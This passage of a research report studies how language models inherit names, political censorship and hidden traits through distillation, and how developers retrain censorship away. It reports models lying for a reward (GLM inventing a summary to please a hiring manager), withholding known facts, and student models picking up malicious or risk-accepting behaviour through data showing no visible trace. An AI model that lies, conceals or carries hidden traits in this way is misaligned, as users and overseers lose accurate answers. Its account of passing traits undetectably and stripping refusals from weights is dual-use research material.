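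Qwen gave official positions under every name, regardless of where its developer was said to be located. With 48 answers per name, its true rate of uncensored answers under any one name could still be as high as about 7%. Qwen probably knows the facts it leaves out, because Casademunt and colleagues found that other Qwen3 models sometimes reveal facts they usually withhold. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) links a pattern of internal activity in Qwen3 to Chinese government positions, which suggests that Qwen's political slant is in the weights themselves.

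For Kimi K3, the test mostly measured Moonshot's filter, which rejected 40 of the 48 requests before they reached the model, whatever name the prompt gave. Only the questions about Xinjiang got through, and K3 answered all of them with the Chinese government's position.

### Lying for a reward

In one scenario, the user is a hiring manager who claims to have asked the model half an hour earlier to summarise a 50-page document, which does not exist. The manager asks if it has finished and says that only candidates who say yes will get the job. GLM made up a summary when the system prompt was empty, but refused to lie when it was given Claude's name.

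Across all five scenarios, the results for GLM were:

| What the system prompt contained | Answers in which GLM lied |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63–69% |
| Only the date | 43% |
| Claude's name | 22% |
| Any assistant identity, including ChatGPT, GLM or just "helpful assistant" | 20–40% |

GLM's rate of lying was more than 40 points lower with Claude's name in the prompt than with an empty prompt. But the date alone accounted for at least 20 points of that drop, and GLM's own name or a generic description of an assistant had about the same effect as Claude's name. Comparing only the empty prompt with Claude's name would therefore have led the researchers to attribute the whole drop to Claude. They suspect that GLM lies so often with an empty prompt because it has no indication that it is working as an assistant.

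Claude's name did not consistently make other models more honest. Qwen lied less under it, but Llama's rate of lying rose from 74% to 87% and Gemma's from 87% to 97%. A prompt that assigns an identity may cue these models to play along. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K3 almost never lied under either prompt. K3 always wrote out its reasoning first, because Moonshot's interface doesn't let users turn that off, but this probably doesn't explain its honesty, since GLM still lied often with reasoning turned on.

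A name can also change a model's behaviour when the model has learned no character to go with it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match the names of two assistants with good and bad words. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in 51% of its choices, close to chance. This rose to 91% when the system prompt named it ChatGPT and fell to 0.4% when the prompt named it Claude.

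Telling the models "You are not ChatGPT" did not have the same effect as telling them "You are ChatGPT", so mentioning the name wasn't enough. When the prompt named the models "Kingo", after an assistant that Lehr and colleagues had invented, they favoured even Kingo, whose character no model can have learned from training data. So a tester who sees a model's behaviour change along with its name can't conclude that the model learned the behaviour from the assistant with that name.

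### GLM's impression of Claude

The researchers also counted a few mannerisms in the answers to the lying scenarios. They had chosen these by hand:

| Share of answers containing | GLM by default | GLM under Claude's name | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preface such as "I want to be direct with you" | 12% | 42% | 88% |
| "genuinely" | 28% | 69% | 92% |
| "I appreciate" | 11% | 61% | 1% |
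| Dashes | 54% | 93% | 0% |

Using Claude's name moved GLM towards Sonnet on the first two phrases and away from it on the other two. The average gap between the two models across all four phrases grew from about 51 percentage points to 56. The researchers describe the result as a stereotype of how Claude talks. GLM could have learned it from imitations of Claude on the web, or from older versions of Claude that wrote differently. Finding out how much of the change is specific to Claude would require counting the same phrases when GLM uses ChatGPT's name.

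Kimi K3's mannerisms barely changed under Claude's name. Its use of "genuinely" fell from 56% to 48%, and its use of the direct preface stayed at 11%.

Most of GLM's other behaviour stayed the same under every name. When a user repeatedly rejected Gemma, its answers seemed more and more distressed until it "self-terminated", as the researchers put it. Gemma did this in all nine runs even under the name Claude, and none of the other models did it under the name Gemma.

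### A Qwen model with Claude's name

These tests changed the model's name in the prompt, whereas Zhong changed it through training. Zhong used the Qwen3.5-397B-A17B model that claimed to be Claude in 40.3% of its answers after training on 1,000 of Claude's everyday answers, and asked it 20 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects, five times each. A judge sorted the answers by whether they asserted the Chinese government's position, refused, gave both sides or criticised the government.

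Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o almost never asserted the Chinese government's position. Every fine-tuned version of Qwen did so significantly more often, including the one trained on Claude's answers. That version called Taiwan an inalienable part of China all five times, while Sonnet 4 called Taiwan's status "complex and contested".

The model gave Claude's name in fewer than half of its answers, so a small political change would be easy to miss. If Claude's politics came with its name, and each answer had a 40.3% chance of taking Claude's side, the model would still have had about an 8% chance (0.597⁵) of asserting Beijing's position on Taiwan five times out of five. The other 19 questions strengthen the result, but it comes from a single training run. The result shows that the model did not adopt Claude's positions wholesale. To detect a partial shift, Zhong would need several runs and a close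 comparison with Qwen models trained on human answers.

The training data probably also matters. Conmy's Llama student picked up its teacher's denials about China, but it learned from 20 times as many answers as Zhong's Qwen model and had no earlier assistant training. Zhong's model had already learned how to answer questions about Taiwan, and a thousand everyday answers were unlikely to change that.

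### Which hypothesis fits which model

Qwen fits the label hypothesis best, at least for politics. In both experiments, its answers about China did not depend on whether it used Claude's name, although each experiment tested a different Qwen model.

GLM comes closest to having a second character, and the researchers conclude that it has a selectable Claude persona. The controls support a less specific conclusion, that GLM can imitate a Western assistant and adds a few exaggerated mannerisms when the name is Claude. Even a true Claude persona wouldn't prove distillation, because GLM could have learned it from web text about Claude.

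For Kimi K3, the researchers favour the view that Claude's character and K3's own have merged, because the name Claude changed nothing and K3 was already about as honest as Claude. But their tests had little chance of revealing a second character. The filter blocked most of the political questions, and K3 lied in only about 1% of answers by default, so the name could hardly have made it more honest. K3 also accepted the name only half the time.

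K3's default behaviour doesn't settle whether it absorbed Claude's manner or learned only the name. K3's honesty resembled GPT-5.2's as much as Claude's. On personality questionnaires, K3 was statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6 on seven of eight traits, but GLM matched Sonnet almost as well. The best evidence that K3 absorbed Claude's manner comes from outside this study, where three strong models attributed nearly all of K3's writing to Claude.

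Training can also change the name a model claims without changing its writing style, so neither is a reliable sign of the other. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, teachers instructed to answer as themselves produced students that claimed the teacher's name 5.9 percentage points more often, although the students' writing was no easier to recognise. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 12.6, which includes zero, so this result needs repeating.

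### Conduct without a name

Berczi and colleagues never saw a large change in conduct unless the model also took on the new identity. But they tested personas they had deliberately given to the models. In distillation, conduct can change even when the data contains no persona.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people when this helped it reach a goal, and another copy to avoid them. Both copies then served as teachers by answering ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, and trained student models from three model families on the answers. They then tested the students on new scenarios that required a choice between an operational goal and people's safety.

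IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided the harmful choice in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher, but in 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 58.7% and 31.0%. With teachers built from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker and Granite hardly showed it, so the effect depends on which teacher and student are paired. Asking the student "Who are you?" would not reveal it.

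## Training the censorship and the false names away

A developer can keep a teacher's unwanted traits out of a student by changing the training data or the base model. If the traits get in anyway, the developer can train the finished model again to remove them. Correcting a model's name probably won't remove its censorship, since Zhong's Qwen model took on Claude's name but kept its own answers about Taiwan.

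### Changing the data or the base model

The easiest measure is to filter the teacher's answers, but a search for company names lets some names through, and a search for stock refusals misses answers that recite the government's line. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) used a second language model as a judge instead. They collected several answers to each question from the model being tested and had the judge label each one. They combined the labels into a score from −1 (the model answers) to +1 (it refuses), giving more weight to the answers the tested model was more likely to write. They counted an answer that only repeats the government's line as a refusal.

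A developer could use such a judge to clean training data, but would still have to decide which subjects to check. For example, Conmy's filter for China-sensitive content didn't stop the student model from learning its teacher's denials.

Rewriting the teacher's answers in another style works better against false names. Training on Zhong's "caveman" version of Claude's answers nearly stopped two of three student models from picking up Claude's name. But few developers want an assistant that writes like this, and a model that rewrote the answers in good English would pass on its own habits. Rewriting is unlikely to help with censorship, because the reworded answers would still repeat the official position.

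Starting from an uncensored base doesn't stop a student from learning censorship later, as the students that began as Llama models show. A developer can also avoid using other companies' models as teachers. Microsoft AI writes in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) that it doesn't distil from other labs and that its datasets are traceable. A model trained under such a policy can still learn from other models' output in its web data.

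On political topics, the most effective prevention so far has been to change which model answers the sensitive questions. When Gemma answered Conmy's prompts about China, the student became mostly honest. Developers have to know the sensitive subjects in advance to do this, which is also the main difficulty in retraining a finished model.

### Putting the right name in

A developer can correct a false name by adding training examples in which a user asks who the assistant is and it answers correctly. LMSYS did this for Vicuna. The method can work very well, as Lee and colleagues found when they tested the finished Qwen2.5 assistants.

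Such examples may fail in languages they don't cover, so a developer has to check which name the model gives itself in each language. A model trained only to avoid one wrong name may use the next most likely name instead, as perhaps happened with Kimi K2.

Later training can undo the correction. Even fine-tuning on human answers made GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1 give their own names much less often. A company that adapts someone else's model should therefore add the examples that teach the model its name at the end of training, or at least test again which name it gives. Users of a hosted model can't tell whether a corrected name, such as Kimi K3's, comes from a change to the weights or from a hidden instruction.

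### Answering, answering truthfully and avoiding a new slant

When a company says it has removed political censorship from a model, it may mean only that the model now answers questions it used to refuse. A tester can measure this by counting refusals, as *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) does. That study deliberately leaves out "soft censorship", such as rewriting history or omitting facts through selective framing.

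A model that answers every question will pass a test that only counts refusals, but its answers may still be false or one-sided. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) describes such an answer from Bespoke-Stratos-32B, which the Californian company Bespoke Labs trained on R1's answers. The model advised a user to approach the subject of Taiwan with "an open mind", then immediately added that Taiwan was an integral part of Chinese territory.

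To check whether the answers are true, a tester needs a list of documented facts, like the one Casademunt and colleagues compiled. Even a truthful model may have acquired a new slant. A model retrained on thousands of answers critical of the Chinese government could learn that a good answer about China is always critical, and start to accept weak accusations along with strong ones. Testing for this requires matched questions about other countries, or a check on whether the model's remaining errors all favour one side.

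These goals can also conflict, because making a model answer more often may increase the number of falsehoods it produces.

### How Perplexity retrained R1

Companies that wanted to offer R1 in early 2025 dealt with its censorship in different ways. Nvidia hosted R1 for business customers, and China Media Project found no sign of retraining in the trial version. In its product information, Nvidia described trustworthy AI as a "shared responsibility" and left such changes to the developers using the model.

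Perplexity retrained the full R1 model and released the result in February as R1 1776, named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. The process, which The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes, went roughly like this:

1. Perplexity's team identified about 300 subjects that China censors.
2. They used these subjects to build a classifier that detects censorship in several languages.
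3. With the classifier, they collected 40,000 user prompts that had previously led to censored answers.
4. They obtained factual answers to these prompts, complete with reasoning.
5. They trained R1 on the prompts and the new answers.

Perplexity said that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts. The reasoning probably mattered because R1 usually skips it when it censors an answer. New answers without reasoning might have reinforced that pattern, which the student model in the Taiwan experiment learned from answers that lacked reasoning.

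The company has not disclosed where the new answers came from. If another developer's model generated them, R1 1776 was also trained on that model's output and could have picked up its name, style or politics.

Perplexity's *R1 1776* describes testing the model for evasive answers on more than 1,000 multilingual examples, the same kind of test the company used on its retrained Llama student. Perplexity reports that R1 1776 handled the sensitive subjects without censorship and matched R1 on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. The evaluation mainly tested whether the model answers. The description doesn't mention a separate check for factual accuracy or for the opposite political slant.

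### What outside testers found

Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 English questions to R1 1776 through Perplexity's interface and found no censored answers. The true censorship rate on questions like these is therefore unlikely to be above about 0.03%.

China Media Project had tested Perplexity's free version in early March 2025 with much worse results. In English, the model discussed most contentious subjects with more nuance than R1. In Chinese, it answered that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China "since ancient times", and that the Chinese government had done an excellent job in Xinjiang. China Media Project gave examples but no count, so its test doesn't show how often R1 1776 recited official positions in Chinese. But the examples show that a model can pass a very large test in English and still fail in another language.

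Naseh and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the two models. They took 600 of the questions, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and asked two OpenAI models which answer was more accurate. For R1, they used the answers it gave after they had written the start of its reasoning.

| Judge | Preferred R1 after reasoning | Preferred R1 1776 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.17% | 41.83% |
| o3 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

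Neither result is likely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 600 questions is about four percentage points. One question was about the Chinese dissident Qin Yongmin, whom R1 1776 described as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 judged both claims false. Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement in the late 1970s, and Qin signed the charter but did not write it.

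Both errors connect Qin with more famous acts of opposition than those Qin actually took part in. One would expect such mistakes if the retraining had taught the model a standard story about Chinese dissidents, but a single example can't establish that it did. R1 1776 may instead have become less accurate about obscure people. Sorting its errors by the side they favour would help distinguish a new slant from a general loss of accuracy.

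The comparison also doesn't show that R1 as released was more accurate. Without help, R1 answered these questions with recitations and refusals, and R1 1776 was clearly more useful. R1 evidently contained more information than its answers normally included, and the retraining did not bring all of it out accurately. The judges' preferences don't measure how many errors either model made, and a judge may also prefer an answer for its style.

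In another comparison, GPT-4.1 judged whether R1 or R1 1776 gave answers closer to those of OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and picked R1 in 69.83% of cases. Naseh and colleagues take this as a sign that R1 1776 may still be biased. This is weak evidence, because answers can differ from an OpenAI model's in many ways unrelated to politics.

### Why rounding the weights might bring refusals back

Rager and colleagues ran their audit on two copies of the 70-billion-parameter Llama student that Perplexity had retrained, one with the usual 16-bit weights and one with weights compressed to 8 bits. The compressed copy refused ten groups of politically sensitive subjects, none of which the 16-bit copy refused. When they asked about Tiananmen Square, the compressed copy skipped its reasoning and gave R1's usual refusal. The compression did not undo all of the retraining, since the compressed copy still discussed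 protests, a subject the original student had refused.

One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model but was running the compressed one on its public service. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. The compressed model might explain some of the Chinese answers that China Media Project saw in March.

Compression, or quantisation, saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. In its simplest form, software divides the range of weights into equal steps and rounds each weight w to the nearest one:

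compressed w = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

Here N is the number of bits and Δ is the size of a step. Suppose that the largest weight is 200 and that retraining has moved another weight from 30 to 34 (these numbers are invented and much larger than real weights). With 4 bits, a step is 25, so both 30 and 34 become 25 and the retraining has no effect on that weight. With 8 bits, a step is about 1.56. The old weight becomes about 29.7 and the new one about 34.4, so most of the change survives.

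Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, showed that compressing a model can restore knowledge it was trained to forget. They trained models to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels without losing other abilities. Such training usually changes the weights very little. At full precision, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but after compression to 4 bits they retained 83%. With one method, a score for reproducing the novels word for word was 13.0 at full precision, 12.4 at 8 bits and 75.6 at 4 bits.

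These results don't fit Perplexity's model very well. Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit copies behaved much like the originals, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports the same general pattern. If rounding simply erased Perplexity's changes, the refusals should have returned mainly at 4 bits, but Rager and colleagues saw them at 8 bits.

Perplexity's retraining may have changed the weights even less than the forgetting experiments did. Or the refusals may depend on a close choice between reasoning and stopping at the start of the response. R1's students often end their reasoning as soon as it begins, and a small rounding error might make the model stop when it would otherwise have reasoned. The two copies may also have run on software that handled the start of the reasoning differently, in which case compression would not be the cause. Rager and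 colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers could do so with a fairly simple experiment. They could run the original student and the retrained one in the same software at 16, 8 and 4 bits, count how many of their weights become identical after rounding, and measure the probability that each copy ends its reasoning immediately. If few weights match at 8 bits but that probability rises sharply, a finely balanced choice would be the better explanation.

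Developers can try to make retraining survive compression by changing some weights more. Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate but changed only the parts of the network most relevant to the unwanted knowledge. This largely prevented the knowledge from returning when the model was compressed to 4 bits, but in one case the model's score on a test of general factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to zero. The safest check is to rerun the censorship tests on the exact copy that users will receive.

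### Microsoft's retrained R1

Microsoft used far more data than Perplexity for its version of R1. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* lists about 350,000 multilingual examples on subjects with reported biases, and 110,000 safety examples from the public training data for Tulu 3, an open model. Microsoft had R1 write the reasoning and answers for both sets.

Microsoft had R1 write the corrected answers even though R1 was itself censored. R1 could answer nearly all of the 10,030 sensitive questions once its reasoning had started, but Microsoft doesn't explain how it obtained uncensored answers from R1 or checked them for accuracy.

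Microsoft tested its model against R1 and R1 1776. The political test used 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 had censored. The safety test used 320 requests for harmful or copyrighted material, taken from the public collection HarmBench.

| Test | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncensored answers | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| How well answers addressed the question (0–4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
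| Harmful requests that succeeded | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Mathematics problems in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |

The two retrained models were equally likely to answer, but MAI-DS-R1's answers were more relevant to the question. The relevance score doesn't measure truth, so a false answer about the right subject could still score well. Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 may have kept some of R1's biases, and the results don't include a test for whether retraining introduced a new slant.

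If Chinese was one of the 11 languages, R1 1776's 99.1% also makes it less likely that language alone explains the Chinese recitations that China Media Project saw. Perplexity's claim that retraining left R1's reasoning intact holds up for mathematics in English, where R1 scored 97.2% and R1 1776 scored 96.8%, but in Chinese the score fell by more than eight points. Microsoft had an interest in making its own model look better than Perplexity's, so it would be useful if someone independent repeated these tests.

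### Training for honesty in general

Perplexity and Microsoft both needed lists of censored subjects, which can be incomplete. Training a model to be honest in general might avoid the need for a list. Casademunt and colleagues tried this on two censored Qwen3 models, using two kinds of training example. In one, the system prompt encourages the assistant to deceive the user, but the assistant answers honestly. In the other, the assistant has just deceived the user and now admits it.

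This training, which included nothing about the censored subjects, raised the smaller model's share of revealed facts to 73%. Examples written by the censored models themselves generally worked better than examples from Western models, perhaps because they were closer to how the censored models already wrote.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful. When Casademunt and colleagues kept Alpaca's questions but replaced the answers with DeepSeek's, the models became less honest. They made this comparison on only ten questions, but it fits Conmy's finding that a censored teacher can make a student less truthful through answers on other subjects.

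Fine-tuning on Alpaca may have helped by weakening the censorship training rather than by teaching honesty. Casademunt and colleagues saw a similar effect without any training when they placed unrelated exchanges before a sensitive question. The censorship in these models seems fairly easy to disrupt.

Other developers edit a model's weights directly to make it refuse less often. The edited model can answer more questions, but its answers aren't necessarily true. Casademunt and colleagues tested such models, as well as prompting and honesty training, and none of these methods removed all the false answers.

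### Could this also remove safety refusals?

A common objection to this work is that a method for removing political refusals could also remove refusals to help with weapons or cyberattacks. The concern is reasonable, because the two kinds of refusal look alike and may depend on some of the same patterns inside the network. Because of this similarity, Casademunt and colleagues tested direct weight editing, a method designed for refusals of harmful requests, on political censorship.

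Evidence so far suggests that careful training can remove censorship without removing safeguards against harmful requests. In Microsoft's tests, harmful requests succeeded slightly more often with R1 1776 than with R1, but the difference was about 13 requests out of 320, which could be chance. R1's safeguards were already weak, since 44.1% of the requests succeeded before any retraining, and a model with stronger safeguards might lose more. The success rate rose most for misinformation requests, from 50.0% to 64.8%. A model trained to write freely about politics may also be more likely to write political falsehoods on request, but this category was only a small part of the test.

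MAI-DS-R1 answered political questions as freely as R1 1776, but harmful requests succeeded less than half as often as they did with R1. The 110,000 safety examples probably caused this drop. Part of it came from requests for copyrighted material, whose success rate fell from 75.0% to 26.3%, but the rate for ordinary harmful requests also fell, from 25.8% to 12.6%.

García-Ferrero and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model while it was running, without retraining it. The model stopped refusing politically sensitive questions but still refused harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set.

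These results show that a developer can choose to keep the safety refusals. Anyone with a model's weights can still remove those refusals by choosing different training examples. The same techniques can also add censorship. García-Ferrero and colleagues made their model refuse political subjects that it would otherwise have discussed.

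## Traits that pass through data that never mentions them

Filtering a teacher's answers works only if a person or a program can tell which answers carry the unwanted trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) passed a fondness for owls to student models through lists of numbers in which neither people nor other models could find the trait. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026 as "Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data".

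### Owls in lists of numbers

The main experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers, with answers such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

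The student named owls much more often than the original model did, and more often than a second student trained on numbers from a teacher that had no instruction about animals.

In a later replication, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model told to love cats. The students named cats as their favourite animal in 3% to 87% of their answers, depending on the fine-tuning method.

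Cloud and colleagues got similar results with other animals, with trees, and with computer code or worked mathematics in place of number lists. Students also picked up harmful behaviour from a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code. This happened even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. It also happened in another test, where they kept only mathematical reasoning that was correct and harmless. The researchers read many of the examples themselves and had language models search for the trait, but neither method reliably found it.

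The effect is uneven. In Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found it for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes but not for most other animals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight new kinds of training task, but in the summary-based task, a preference for whales passed almost completely and one for giraffes did not pass at all. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to skills such as counting letters, and describes it as sensitive to the precise set-up. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a student to process the text prompts for an image generator, which then drew the student's preferred animal more often.

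Students also don't always pick up the teacher's exact preference. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, told teachers to prefer one of 30 colours, animals or cities and measured how much the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers rose. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. For instance, a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". Results also depend on how the test is worded. Many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained replied "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but kept mentioning their teacher's animal in answers to everyday questions.

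The most important limit is that, with one exception, preferences did not pass between different models. When a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano wrote the numbers, the preference passed to a student built on the same model but not to one built on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained some subtle meaning related to owls, the Qwen student should have been able to learn it too. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other. Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained both from the same earlier version.

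### Why the same starting weights help

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Its core is short when the student is trained to reduce squared error, the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

Let θ₀ be the list of all the weights that teacher and student start with. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction of the change and ε is a small number. Now choose any input at all, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, so that J gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output. On this input, the teacher's outputs have moved by approximately

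εJΔ

The student still has the weights θ₀, so this is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of half the squared gap is −εJᵀJΔ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by

ηεJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this change with Δ tells us whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ · (ηεJᵀJΔ) = ηε‖JΔ‖²

The right-hand side is a squared length multiplied by two positive numbers, so it cannot be negative. This means that, for any input, the student's step does not go against the teacher's change, and it goes at least partly in the same direction if the change affected the teacher's outputs on that input.

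A student that moves in a similar direction to its teacher does not necessarily come to prefer owls. But suppose the teacher's change was one gradient step that lowered some loss L, such as its error on questions about owls. Then Δ = −∇L, and the student's step changes L by about −ηε‖JΔ‖². So the student gets better at the teacher's task, or at worst stays the same, without seeing an example of it.

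A model with two weights, a and b, can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose its answer to a question about numbers is a × b and its score for owls is a. The teacher and student both start with a = 1 and b = 2, so both answer 2. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 1.1, which changes its answer to 2.2. The student is trained only on that answer. For this question, the student's J is (b, a), or (2, 1), and the gap between the two answers is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.05, the student's weights change by 0.05 × 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.02, 0.01), which raises its score for owls from 1 to 1.02.

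A second student starts with a = −1 and b = −2. It also answers 2, so nobody could distinguish it from the first by asking about numbers. But its J is (−2, −1), and the same lesson moves its weights the other way:

| | Starting weights | Answer about numbers | Weights after one step | Score for owls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher | (1, 2) | 2 → 2.05 | (1.02, 2.01) | 1 → 1.02 |
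| Different start | (−1, −2) | 2 → 2.05 | (−1.02, −2.01) | −1 → −1.02 |

Both students have moved equally far towards the teacher's answer about numbers, but the second now scores owls lower than before. When the student (S) and teacher (T) start from different weights, each has its own matrix, and the inner product becomes ηε(J_SΔ) · (J_TΔ). This product is no longer a square, so it can be positive, negative or zero. Two real models would usually also give different answers before any training, and much of the student's early learning would go towards reducing that difference, which has nothing to do with owls.

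The theorem therefore doesn't rule out transfer between different models. It only removes the guarantee.

### How far one step can take the argument

Even with the same starting weights, the guarantee is weak. It covers a single small step of plain gradient descent, while fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps, usually with an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. In the owl experiment, the student also learned from sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full outputs, and the system prompt did not change the teacher's weights, so there was no Δ.

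In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that adding one fixed vector to the internal activity of two open models had nearly the same effect as the teacher's system prompt. Adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing some weights slightly, so a teacher with a prompt behaves roughly like the fine-tuned teacher in the theorem. They argue that the student learns to reproduce this vector and therefore picks up the preference.

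Small image classifiers are closer to the theorem's assumptions. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher network ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a few extra outputs with no purpose, and trained it using only the first ten. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, and the student learned to recognise digits.

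*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis of this experiment to many steps. The clean square disappears because the weights keep changing and training examples interfere with one another, but part of it remains and keeps pushing the student towards the teacher's task.

The squared length can also be close to zero. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. They then trained students with the same starting weights to copy only the teachers' ordinary outputs on handwritten digits. In a small, simple network, the student made the mistake about 41% as often as its teacher. In two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the mistake hardly passed to the student, because learning it had barely affected the teacher's outputs on digits. In the experiments with extra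 outputs, moving the teacher further from its starting weights at first improved the student's accuracy, but very large changes reduced it, which is expected if the theorem's approximation holds only near the starting point.

### What carries the preference in the numbers

Researchers disagree about which feature of the numbers the student learns from. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that small alterations, such as shuffling the numbers within each answer, stop the student from picking up the trait. This suggests that the student learns from the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

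Tang and colleagues found otherwise in some small models. They counted how often a teacher with a preference began an answer with each number. They then replaced every number in a neutral model's answers with one drawn at random according to those frequencies, so that neither the order of the numbers nor the prompt could affect the result. In three versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, students trained on the random numbers still showed 40–92% of the original transfer. In four OLMo models with about a billion parameters, the figure was only 5–36%.

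For some Pythia models, much of the signal is that the teacher picks certain numbers more often. An auditor with access to the teacher's base model could look for this by comparing how often the two models produce each number. In earlier experiments with larger assistants, including GPT-4.1 nano and models from the Qwen and Gemma families, shuffling numbers across answers removed most of the effect, so comparing frequencies would probably not detect the signal in those models.

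### Different weights, data and sizes

Tang and colleagues also tested how much two models must have in common for a trait to pass between them. They used families of small open models whose developers had varied one aspect of pretraining at a time, and retrained two models because some published versions did not differ as labelled. They measured the probability that a student gives to the teacher's animal and compared it with that of a control student trained on neutral numbers.

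Most pairs of different models showed little or no effect, so the researchers counted the runs in which a student beat every control. Of the runs that did, they report the median rise over the matching control:

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
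| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and pretraining text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

"Initial weights" here means a model's random weights before pretraining, but the theorem is about the weights just before the teacher acquires its trait. Two Pythia models with the same initial weights end pretraining with different weights if they are trained on the data in a different order. Only the rows for the same model meet the theorem's condition, and they show by far the strongest transfer.

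The other rows show that transfer can happen without it. With both ingredients different, Tang and colleagues found that 19% of runs scored above every control, when chance would rarely have produced more than about 2%. The median rise of 0.8 points covers only those runs, so the typical effect across all runs was smaller. A few runs rose far more, by up to 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language, which a developer would notice. The OLMo students hardly had this problem.

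Larger models show a similar contrast. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Llama model on the same million number sequences, all written by a Qwen teacher told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

Transfer through numbers is therefore a poor explanation for most of the inheritance between companies' models. The six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 all started from Qwen or Llama weights, and the finance experiment in which an OpenAI model picked up none of DeepSeek's censorship also paired unrelated models. Conditions for this kind of transfer are much better within a single company. DeepSeek's V3 assistant and R1 share a base model and some fine-tuning data, so a trait of V3 could in principle have reached R1 through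 samples that showed no visible sign of the trait, although nobody has shown that this happened.

Differences between the teacher and student models mattered less in on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text that the student writes. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. When Tang and colleagues varied the pretraining ingredients, students with the same weights as their teacher had no consistent advantage. However, it did matter which model was the teacher. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them.

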